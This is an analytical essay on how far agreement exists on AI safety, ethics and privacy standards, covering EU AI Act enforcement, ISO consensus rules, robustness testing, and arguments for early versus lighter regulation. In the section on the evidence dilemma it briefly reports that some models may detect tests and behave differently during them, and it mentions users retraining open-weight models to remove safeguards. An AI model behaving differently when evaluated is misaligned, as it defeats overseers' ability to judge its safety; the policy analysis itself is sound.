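# Whether there is consensus on AI safety, ethics and privacy standards, and the case for acting quickly

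## What a standard is and what counts as agreement

An artificial intelligence (AI) standard, loosely defined, is any published rule about how people should build, test or use AI systems. Governments, companies, professional bodies and research groups have issued many since the late 2010s, with names ranging from "principles" to "regulation". As of December 2026, these groups widely agree on the general principles that AI systems should be safe and fair and should respect people's privacy. They agree much less on how to test a system for these qualities, how much failure to tolerate, and who has the authority to decide.

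AI safety, AI ethics and privacy overlap, so typical failures explain them better than formal definitions. AI safety is about preventing serious harm, such as passengers dying because software that controls part of a transport network fails. It also covers deliberate misuse and systems that act against their developers' intentions. AI ethics is about whether a system treats people rightly, even when it runs as its makers planned. For example, a program that sorts job applications may put some applicants at an unfair disadvantage, with no way for anyone to find out why it ranked them low. Privacy is about who may collect and use information on people. A company might copy faces from websites and security cameras, without targeting anyone in particular, to build a database for facial recognition. All three examples are based on ones in the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to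 the European Union's 2024 law of that name. The law bans building a face database this way, but allows companies to sell the transport software and the recruitment program if they meet certain conditions.

### Four kinds of rule

Calling all of these rules "standards" hides large differences in who writes them, who checks them and what a breach costs.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Who checks it | What follows from a breach |
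|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Any government, company or association | Nobody in particular, since it has no test attached | Criticism at most |
| Voluntary commitment | The company or state that makes the promise, often together with others | Mainly the one who made it | Damage to reputation, but no fine |
| Technical standard | Committees of a standards body | The company itself, its customers or an outside assessor | The company can no longer claim to follow the standard, and may lose a certificate or a contract |
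| Law | A legislature | Regulators and courts | Fines, bans or other penalties |

Principles are the easiest of these to issue. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) cite principles from the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), the European Commission, the Partnership on AI and the White House. They judge that such principles have limited practical effect, because each organisation has wide freedom to decide what they require of it.

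A voluntary commitment can have the same content as a law but carry different consequences when broken. The European Commission's AI Pact invites companies to comply voluntarily with the AI Act's key duties. A company that joins and falls short has broken a promise, but once the duty is legally binding, a breach can cost it up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026, *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*). A regulator can also demand explanations. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that the Commission had questioned the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

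A technical standard is voluntary in itself, though a law can give it legal weight. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation, so an assessor can tell which sentences a company must satisfy to meet the standard. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites one, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume that it meets the legal duties the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, in its October 2026 update, lists one such standard for AI so far, on quality management.

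### What "consensus" means, and to whom

Standards bodies say they develop standards by consensus, a technical term that outsiders easily misread. *Directives, Part 1*, the joint rulebook of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important group with a stake in the matter (ISO/IEC, 2026). The committee must also try to hear all parties and reconcile their arguments. A note adds that consensus "need not imply unanimity".

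The chair judges when the committee has reached consensus, consulting the committee manager and, if necessary, the project leader. The committee's leaders also decide, case by case, whose interests count. If an important group maintains an objection through minuted meetings, the leaders must try in good faith to resolve it, but the committee can proceed even if they fail. Objectors who lose can appeal.

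National standards bodies then vote on the draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members (countries active in the committee) are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. If forty participating countries cast valid votes and no other country votes, the standard passes with up to ten against. These rules, in an edition that ISO (2026) brought into force on 5 October, are a sensible way to get a document finished, but approval under them is not evidence that specialists outside the committee accept the standard's content or that its tests work.

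Scientists have no chair to declare that they agree. They converge on a view because separate lines of evidence support it, and an outsider can only estimate how many of them hold it, for example through a survey. Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 requirements for auditing AI systems from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate each one. About 81% of the 5,504 ratings expressed agreement or strong agreement. Unlike a chair's ruling, a survey shows how much dissent there is as well as how much agreement. But these ratings record only what practitioners think an audit should cover, and nobody has yet shown that audits built on these requirements catch more faults.

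Agreement between states can require even less. Hill (2015), in *Paragraph on "Consensus"*, an informal post to an Internet Governance Forum mailing list, writes that the United Nations has no formal definition of consensus. In practice, the chair proposes to approve a text, and it passes "by consensus" if no delegation formally objects. A government may stay silent because it agrees, or because the wording is loose enough to accept. A declaration requires each state to actively sign it, but a government that signs the statement "AI should be safe" does not commit itself to any particular test.

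### Four levels of agreement

Much of the argument about whether consensus exists comes from people who have different questions in mind. It helps to separate four levels at which they can agree:

1. The value: is this quality worth having?
2. The priority: which form of it matters most in a given use, and what should give way when it conflicts with something else?
3. The method of measurement: what test shows whether a system has it?
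4. The limit, together with who enforces it: what result is good enough, and who acts when a system falls short?

It is easy to agree on the value because it rules out almost nothing. Each later level rules out more, so more people have a reason to object. One example is the demand that an AI system be "robust", which means roughly that it keeps working acceptably when conditions change.

#### The value

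Few people oppose robustness. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which are those in sensitive uses such as recruitment or medical devices, to reach an "appropriate level" of robustness throughout their lifecycle (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists resilience as a characteristic of trustworthy AI in its risk management framework. Researchers in different subfields define robustness differently, but *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) finds that all the definitions share the idea that performance should stay stable.

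#### The priority

That idea leaves open which aspect of performance should stay stable, and against what. Tamponi and colleagues call these the "robustness of what" and the "robustness to what". A video filter for children should above all keep harmful videos out, even if it blocks some harmless ones, so its precision should stay stable. Precision here is the share of the videos it lets through that are harmless. A shop that uses cameras to detect thieves may care most about recall, the share of thieves that the system catches, and accept false alarms to keep it high.

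People who agree that AI systems should be robust may also have different disturbances in mind. In its discussion of misuse, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) treats robustness under Article 15 as a system's ability to keep working as intended while people deliberately try to get round its safeguards, and it deals with other kinds of robustness separately. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) also includes component failures and data that gradually drift away from what the system learned on. Which kind of protection is worth the money depends on the use. Protection against attackers is vital for a self-driving car, but an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus may have little need of it.

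Owotogbe and colleagues note that making a system more robust can also worsen other qualities people value, including accuracy, fairness, privacy, explainability and cost. Two hospitals with different priorities could reasonably disagree about whether to give up some accuracy on ordinary scans to gain protection against tampered ones.

#### The method of measurement

Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies that use the same broad type of neural network to detect disease in medical images. The first study looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides. The researchers deliberately altered the images, using six methods of attack at three strengths each, and counted how often the alterations caused errors. The second study looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The researchers trained the network on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and then tested it on American ones, without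 simulating any attacks.

Both studies used the AUROC as their main figure before and after the change. It measures how reliably a system ranks diseased images above healthy ones (1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance). The studies tested different things, although a reader who saw only the two figures could take them for results of the same test. A hospital could learn nothing about tampering from a good result on American X-rays. Owotogbe and colleagues make the general point that evidence of robustness to one type of change does not establish robustness to every other.

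There are more methods to choose from than these two studies suggest. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* lists stress tests with extreme loads, checks that the operator monitors changes in the data, and "chaos engineering", in which engineers deliberately cause faults in a realistic setting to see whether the system recovers. Mathematical proof is sometimes possible, but only under restrictive assumptions. Experts can accept all of these methods as legitimate and still disagree about which one a company should have to pass.

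#### The limit and who enforces it

Suppose now that everyone has settled on a measure of performance, *M*, and on the changes to test against. One common way to define robustness is as a bounded loss:

*M*(ordinary conditions) − *M*(changed conditions) ≤ *d*

Someone still has to choose *d*. If a system's AUROC falls from 0.95 at the hospital where its developers trained it to 0.88 elsewhere, the loss is 0.07, so the system passes if *d* is 0.10 and fails if *d* is 0.05. Further testing of the system won't determine which value to use, because the choice depends on how much harm the extra errors do and how much of that harm people will accept.

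The AI Act does not set a value for *d*. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* summary, technical solutions should suit a system's risks and context, and the law leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Meanwhile, companies have to interpret "appropriate" for themselves. Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank's software and compliance teams to turn Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist of questions for developers of recruitment systems. Such a checklist helps a company collect its evidence, but it does not establish how much risk society will accept.

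Bisconti and Galisai think a general technical standard cannot fill the gap, since a rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want general standards to describe families of tests, and separate documents to set the limits for each sector. Tamponi and colleagues argue for much the same arrangement. In a 2024 report they discuss, the Commission's Joint Research Centre preferred a small number of requirements for all sectors, with special provisions only where strictly necessary. It also wanted these requirements to be clear and prescriptive enough to apply to particular uses, which Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible. Their objection seems right for numerical limits, though a common standard could still settle vocabulary and documentation. European work on a separate robustness standard began only on 4 August 2026,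 according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN. A DIN entry from May 2025 had accuracy and robustness together in one document.

People who agree on a numerical limit can still disagree about who must meet it and how compliance is checked. NIST's framework is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no fine. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is enforceable with fines, will bind high-risk uses such as recruitment from 2 December 2027, and AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. Even then, as Bisconti and Galisai note, the EU's product rules offer several ways to show conformity, from a company's internal checks to assessment with an outside body. A manufacturer may accept the limit but object to outsiders rerunning its tests, while a patients' group may not trust the limit without that outside check.

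## The case for common rules before the evidence is complete

Agreement at all four levels, from the value down to the limit and its enforcement, could take many years. Many scientists, officials and even heads of AI companies want common rules well before then. They rely on four arguments: evidence about AI arrives late, AI improves faster than institutions write rules, a company that is careful alone loses ground to its competitors, and some mistakes are irreversible. A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the others.

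### The evidence dilemma

More than 100 independent experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, produced the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research. Its first edition, from January 2025, described an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on thin evidence may impose useless or unnecessary measures, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or last until it is too late for prevention. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains that the 2026 edition still describes both risks. In AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, Bengio calls the gap between technical progress and effective safeguards "a critical challenge". The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated June 2026), so people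 who cite it as a call for binding rules are drawing their own conclusion.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts more weight on the danger of delay. It says that by the time the evidence exists, "it might be too late" to make the decisions that need it. Its forty authors, who belong to a panel the General Assembly set up in 2025, present this as their broad consensus and do not speak for the UN or any government. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, so the two reports are not entirely independent.

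The panel gives several reasons why evidence lags. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their day, also design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly receive the results those companies choose to share. Tests also become less useful as models improve. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95% in 2026, and a test can no longer rank the leading models once they all score about 95%. Some models may also detect tests and behave differently during them.

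Computer security is the panel's clearest example of evidence arriving suddenly. A benchmark called CyberGym requires an AI agent to reproduce known security flaws in real software, across 1,507 tasks. The best systems succeeded on 22.6% of them a year before the panel wrote, and on 83.1% by 2026. Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, then fixed 423 in April 2026 with the help of such models. An official who asked in early 2025 for proof that AI could find serious flaws in large numbers would have seen little, and a year later would have had very little time to prepare. The Firefox repairs show that the same abilities also help defenders.

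A small calculation shows why supporters of early rules do not think they need proof. Suppose a rule costs society an amount *c* whether or not the danger is real, through delayed products and extra paperwork. Suppose the danger is real with probability *p*, and that in this case a rule in force now prevents a loss *L* that a later rule would not. Acting now is then the better bet when

*p* × *L* > *c*

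If *L* is fifty times *c*, any probability above 2% is enough. If *L* is only twice *c*, the probability has to exceed 50%.

Researchers disagree widely about *p*, but *L* deserves as much attention because it is easy to misread. *L* is the part of the harm that an early rule would actually prevent. It can be zero even in an enormous disaster, if the rule does not work or a later one would have worked just as well. The argument therefore needs some evidence about rules as well as risks, and the panel's own findings pose a problem for it. The panel writes that dozens of governance instruments are already in use around the world, but that they "rarely measure real-world effectiveness".

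This seems to me a weak point for rules that fix a detailed limit, and much less of one for rules that produce information.

A duty to report incidents, or to let outside testers examine a model, is a modest burden and produces the data needed to write a stricter rule later. The panel lists incident reporting, monitoring after release and deeper access for trusted evaluators among the possible responses, and calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

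### Speed

Legislatures and standards committees are slow, often for good reasons. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, grants that governments should not use their powers hastily. But he argues that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses.

The United Nations panel cites one study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. Length here means the time a human expert would need, and not how long the machine runs. Compare that with the roughly 41 months that one European standard took, EN 18286 on quality management. If the doubling held steady throughout, task length would grow by a factor of

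2^(41/7) ≈ 58 at the slower rate, or 2^(41/4) ≈ 1,200 at the faster one.

An agent that could manage one-hour tasks when work on the standard began would manage tasks of either about a week and a half or about seven months by the time the work ended, assuming a 40-hour working week.

This is an illustration, not a measurement of what happened during those months. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. A chart in the panel's report shows task length doubling every 6.6 months over the longer run and every 4.6 months since October 2024, which would give factors of about 74 and 480. The same chart includes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines roughly 40 benchmarks into one score. That index has risen by 15.3 points a year since April 2024, up from 8.1 before. At that rate it would rise about 52 points in 41 months, which sounds much less dramatic than "1,200-fold".

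The length of the tasks an agent can complete also does not measure how dangerous it is. An agent that can do a month of routine bookkeeping may be less dangerous than one that can write a working cyberattack in an hour.

METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, provides more direct evidence on the current pace in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

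METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is very uncertain. The main measurement gave a factor of 1.9, other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and it guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work.

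Outsiders also have to take part of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. This is a small example of the evidence dilemma, since the people with the best data on the pace of AI have a commercial reason to withhold it, and here arguably a safety reason too.

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thinks those models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the level of capability at which the company should prepare for greater risk.

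The AI Futures Project, a group that tries to predict when AI will reach particular levels of ability, goes further than METR. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's November forecasts. All of its forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI. The forecasters also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

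These are forecasts, and they changed quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expected dates had barely moved. Less than three months later, they interpreted METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance. Progress was faster than even people who expected it to be fast had predicted, which is a reason to prepare early. The size of the surprise is also a reason to treat the new dates as uncertain. METR's assessment was the largest single influence on those dates, so the two are not independent evidence.

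Rapid progress justifies a rule now only if new abilities bring new dangers before governments can respond in the ordinary way, and if the rule stays useful as models change. A numerical limit tied to one benchmark could be out of date before it takes effect. A duty to test each new model before release should stay useful longer, provided someone keeps replacing the tests. Replacing them may be getting harder, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

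### Competition

Financial pressure might lead a company to be less careful than it wants to be. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom". The United Nations panel thinks rapid international action on shared standards could help avoid such a race, both between companies and between countries.

A simple game with two companies, A and B, shows the mechanism. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to test its next model carefully or rush its release. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each company, with A's first.

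| A's choice | B's choice | No penalty | Penalty of 3 for hurrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Hurry | Careful | 6, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Careful | Hurry | 1, 6 | 1, 3 |
| Hurry | Hurry | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |

In the column without a penalty, A does better by hurrying whatever B does. If B is careful, A gets 6 by hurrying and 5 by being careful. If B hurries, A gets 3 by hurrying and 1 by being careful. B is in the same position, so both hurry and get 3, although each would have got 5 if both had been careful.

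With the penalty, A does better by being careful whatever B does. It gets 5 rather than 3 if B is careful, and 1 rather than 0 if B hurries. Both companies end up better off than in the race without a rule, without either becoming more virtuous.

The penalty could be lower than 3, but it must be more than 2, the amount a company gains by hurrying when its rival hurries too. If the penalty is between 1 and 2, each company does best by copying the other, so both could end up being careful if each trusted the other to be careful, or hurrying if not. A voluntary commitment might be enough in that range. If the penalty is below 1, each company again does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does.

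Enforcement is never perfect, and the game gives some idea of how accurate it must be. Suppose an inspector catches a hurried model with probability *q* and wrongly fails a careful one with probability *r*. A penalty of 3 makes care the better choice in every case only if 3 × (*q* − *r*) is more than 2. An inspector who catches 90% of hurried models but fails 30% of careful ones is not accurate enough, because 3 × (0.9 − 0.3) is 1.8. A larger penalty can make up for a less accurate inspector, but not for one who fails careful and hurried models equally often.

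Who the penalty covers matters as much. If it applies only to A, then B hurries, A does best by staying careful, and B gets 6 while A gets 1. People who make the argument therefore insist on common rules, and they worry about a purely national rule when serious competitors are abroad.

Real companies also face this choice more than once. If the game repeats without end, each company can promise to be careful as long as the other is, and to hurry forever after a betrayal. With these numbers, that threat can keep both careful without any law if each values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But this works only if each can see what the other did and there is a next round. A company that believes the first to build a far more capable AI will win for good expects no later rounds that matter, so the threat would not deter it.

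Events in the autumn of 2026 only partly fit this picture. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that after Amodei's call in September, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match a commitment Anthropic had made on evaluators. Amodei also wanted a waiver from US antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate. Both moves make sense if each company will be careful only when the other is. But *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pre-training, the first large stage of building its next model, until at least January because of safety and security concerns. In the one-round game, no company would delay unless it faced a penalty for going ahead.

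One possible explanation is that a company in the lead can tolerate a delay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. His point does not defeat the argument from competition, and may strengthen the case for public enforcement. But the game treats the two companies as equals, while a rule that preserves everyone's current position benefits the leader more than a challenger. The argument also holds only if companies gain by rushing, as they do in the table. If customers and insurers reward safety enough, careful companies win without a rule. Amodei says Anthropic has tried to create this "race to the top".

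### Irreversibility

A company that finds a serious fault in a model it runs on its own computers can change the model or switch it off. It cannot do this to the copies of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, keep, alter and pass on. The United Nations panel rates developers' ability to limit the misuse of open-weight models as "almost none", because users can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards without the developer seeing it. The panel rates this ability as "maximum but currently insufficient" for models whose parameters companies keep private.

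The same permanence also has advantages. A hospital or a government can run an open-weight model without sending sensitive data abroad, and no foreign company can cut off its access. Irreversibility is therefore not a harm in itself, but it makes a wrong judgement about a release more damaging, which raises *L* in the inequality above. A rule that arrives a month after the release of a dangerous open-weight model does not affect the copies already in circulation.

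Personal data can be just as hard to recover. If someone leaks a database of scraped faces, a court can order its deletion but cannot find every copy, and the people in it can hardly change their faces the way they would change a leaked password.

The argument supports a rule before release only if the model adds something dangerous to what people can already do with existing tools, a test can detect this in advance, and the rule reaches developers wherever they publish. It gives much less support to strict rules for a customer service chatbot that its owner can correct overnight.

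Some people also argue that early practices become entrenched. When he presented the panel's report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" and warned that they and their citizens will lose influence over where AI leads if it keeps advancing without common rules (UN News, 2026). More than a billion people already use conversational AI every week. The panel also recalls that electricity made factories clearly more productive only after their owners redesigned them around electric motors. If firms now rebuild their work around AI systems that keep no proper records, they will have to rebuild it again to comply with a later rule on record-keeping.

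There is less evidence for entrenchment than there is about weights. Companies can change entrenched practices even when doing so is expensive, and governments can make them pay for it. The argument for early rules therefore holds only if correcting practices later would be worse than guessing wrongly now, when a bad standard could also become entrenched.

### Binding standards or a halt

People who accept some or all of these arguments still disagree about what to do next. One group wants binding standards while development continues. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei sets out principles for legislation. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly, but expects progress to "still seem fast". He argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, which is a reason to regulate development rather than forbid it. In OpenAI's *People must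 remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman propose a starting point for shared safety standards. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Superintelligence here means AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Lifland and colleagues reach a similar position through their forecasts. They write that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, developers urgently need to pause or at least slow down considerably, ideally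 through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to make such a system reliably follow human intentions.

The two groups give consensus opposite roles. Binding standards would let a company that meets the current rules go ahead while scientists still disagree, whereas the Statement would let nobody go ahead until scientists largely agree, so any serious doubt would help keep the ban in place. The Statement does not specify what share of scientists would make a broad consensus, which fields they should come from or who would count them. Nobody has the authority to declare agreement on behalf of science, so a government that adopted the ban would have to appoint someone to do it or accept that the ban might never end. Some signatories may be content with that if they think the people who want to build superintelligence should bear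 the burden of proof.

The case for a halt also needs stronger premises than the case for a standard. The possible loss has to be so large and so permanent that no available test is good enough to permit the work. Inspectors have to be able to recognise a project heading for superintelligence before it gets there, and the halt has to bind every developer capable of building it. It must also be possible to learn how to control such a system without first building one. Binding standards need less, but they still require tests that distinguish careful developers from careless ones, and a regulator willing to act on the results. A person can support both, because the Statement's prohibition covers only superintelligence and leaves open what rules should apply to the models people already use.

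## The case for waiting or for lighter rules

A halt and a binding standard both assume that someone can already write a rule worth enforcing. Some researchers, investors, lawyers and politicians doubt this. Most of them want some rules, but they think governments can learn a good deal from real failures first, and that a rushed common standard could do more damage than the delay.

### AI as a normal technology

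The fullest statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published. The essay calls AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which is still a large claim. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor clarify that the word does not mean mundane or predictable.

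They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building products with them, and getting people to change how they work. Methods can improve quickly while products and working habits lag far behind. Factories had to be redesigned around electric motors, for example, so productivity gains did not appear in statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely let an unfinished car learn by trial and error on public roads. The spread of generative AI also looks less dramatic on inspection. About 40% of US adults adopted it within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years, but that comparison ignores how many hours people use generative AI and how much a computer cost.

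If the serious effects come from how AI is used, governments have time to regulate particular uses as problems appear. Narayanan and Kapoor want action in the meantime. They favour "resilience", society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it, over "nonproliferation", which restricts who can obtain powerful AI through policies such as licences or a ban on open-weight models. They expect transparency duties, incident reporting and whistleblower protection to help however AI develops. They argue that nonproliferation cannot work for long, because the knowledge is widespread and training costs keep falling. They also argue that it would leave many products dependent on a few models, so that one flaw would expose them all, much as worms once spread through computers running Microsoft Windows.

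*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that impacts may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with older technologies. The argument from slow diffusion also has a more specific gap, because an attacker can use a capable model without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged this in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a response to the journalist Derek Thompson's essay on whether AI is normal, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Their case on misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability.

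Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders can come out ahead in computer security. Automated tools have beaten unaided humans at finding software flaws for years, and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools because defenders have better access to their own systems. The surge in security fixes to Firefox fits this account. But Firefox has engineers to make the fixes, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that schools, hospitals and power grids often do not. They also admit that the US government has done little of the work that resilience requires. This seriously weakens the case for waiting, because extra time helps only if someone uses it to do that work.

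The same essay calls an intervention "extraordinary" if it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the ordinary lawmaking process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. The essay ranks voluntary evaluations before release low on this scale and a standing power to license models much higher. It also argues that strict control would gain little time, because openly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most.

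Their most recent work leaves more room for rapid progress. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from August 2026, describes a test in which an agent tackles the central question of a good unpublished paper. The study behind it, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had their original authors grade the agents' work. The reviewers firmly rejected the agents' work. Two cases are weak evidence for a general claim, and developers have released stronger models since. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still believe that human and organisational change will set the pace of social transformation.

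METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving faster therefore does not refute them. Fast, widespread damage that ordinary defences failed to contain would count against them much more.

### Fixing the wrong test in place

Every rule needs categories, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation may "prematurely freeze" products and ways of working that are still changing. A law might treat all hiring software as high-risk, grouping a program that decides who gets an interview with one that only reads text from scanned forms. If the law recognises only "fully automated" and "not fully automated" decisions, a company gains nothing by developing better partial oversight, such as sending only the doubtful cases to a person.

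A premature safety test can do harm. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which supports some kinds of early rules, cite a 2024 review of benchmarks designed to test whether AI systems are harmless. Many of the benchmarks mostly measured general capability. If a standards body had written one of these into a safety standard, a developer could have improved its safety score by building a more capable model. Correcting the mistake might have taken years, because standards bodies work slowly, and the EU has already had to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems.

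The objection is weaker against a shared vocabulary or a duty to keep records. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their examples call for flexibility and are not arguments against regulation.

### Costs that favour large firms

Suppose that documentation and an outside audit cost every AI company 2 million euros a year. A company with annual revenue of 2 billion euros would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of 10 million would spend 20%. The small company might leave the market, and the large one would then face less competition. *AI regulation is unsafe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that government in general tends to produce this sort of result, because politicians have incentives to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense.

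In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) raises concerns about proposals for licensed private bodies to verify whether AI systems meet goals set by government. The companies under review would pay the verifiers, which reminds him of the credit-rating agencies. He also fears that licensing would concentrate oversight in a few organisations when defence against misuse needs to spread widely, and that certification would affect competition in ways only loosely related to technical merit.

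Stout gives no figures for compliance costs, which depend heavily on whom a rule covers. A law can spare small firms by applying only to models that cost more than a certain amount to train. Casper and colleagues concede that training cost is a poor guide to danger, but think it good enough for deciding who must register a model, since a mistake would only mean some unnecessary paperwork. They add that many of their proposed duties would be trivial for developers who already plan similar steps, and point to the public commitments of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The duties might be harder to meet for a smaller developer just above the threshold.

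### Existing law and rival approaches

Fraud is a crime even when the fraudster uses AI to imitate a voice, and an employer can break discrimination law with or without recruitment software. According to *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer want governments to enforce laws like these and encourage voluntary standards. R Street (2023), a US think tank, notes that professional and non-governmental bodies have already developed norms for acceptable uses of AI. Stout wants clear rules against specific kinds of misuse and would at least consider identity checks, like those banks make, for customers who seek the most sensitive capabilities.

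Existing law has gaps, however. Stout grants that legal categories such as "surveillance" fit badly once AI can analyse commercially available data on whole populations. A rejected job applicant may have a good discrimination claim but no way to find out how the program ranked her, so the law may need to add a record-keeping duty before it can help. A review in the legal journal Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes, so someone can agree with them about superintelligence and still want those laws now.

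Another argument for holding back is that countries with different rules can learn from one another. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend having several regulators, ideally in competition, rather than one in charge of everything. Policies already vary widely between countries. Casper and colleagues listed 15 policies that would produce evidence about AI risks, and found that by February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine and the UK one, while the US federal government relied mostly on voluntary frameworks.

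Such comparisons could work well for frequent, local harms like biased hiring, provided governments measure the results, which the United Nations panel found they rarely do. They are close to useless for rare disasters. If two countries went ten years without a catastrophe, that would not show whose rules had prevented one, and an open-weight model released in the more permissive country would reach the stricter one anyway.

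### Marginal risk and the burden of proof

People who want to wait often ask for evidence of marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what is possible without it:

marginal risk = risk with the AI system − risk without it

The investor Martin Casado, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks, meaning the risks it adds to those that already exist. If the yearly chance of some kind of attack is 1.0% with the tools people already have and 1.1% once a developer releases a new model, the model's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points, and no rule about the model can remove more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor reason similarly that, because information about biological weapons is already online, governments should restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment, which also stops attackers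 who don't use AI.

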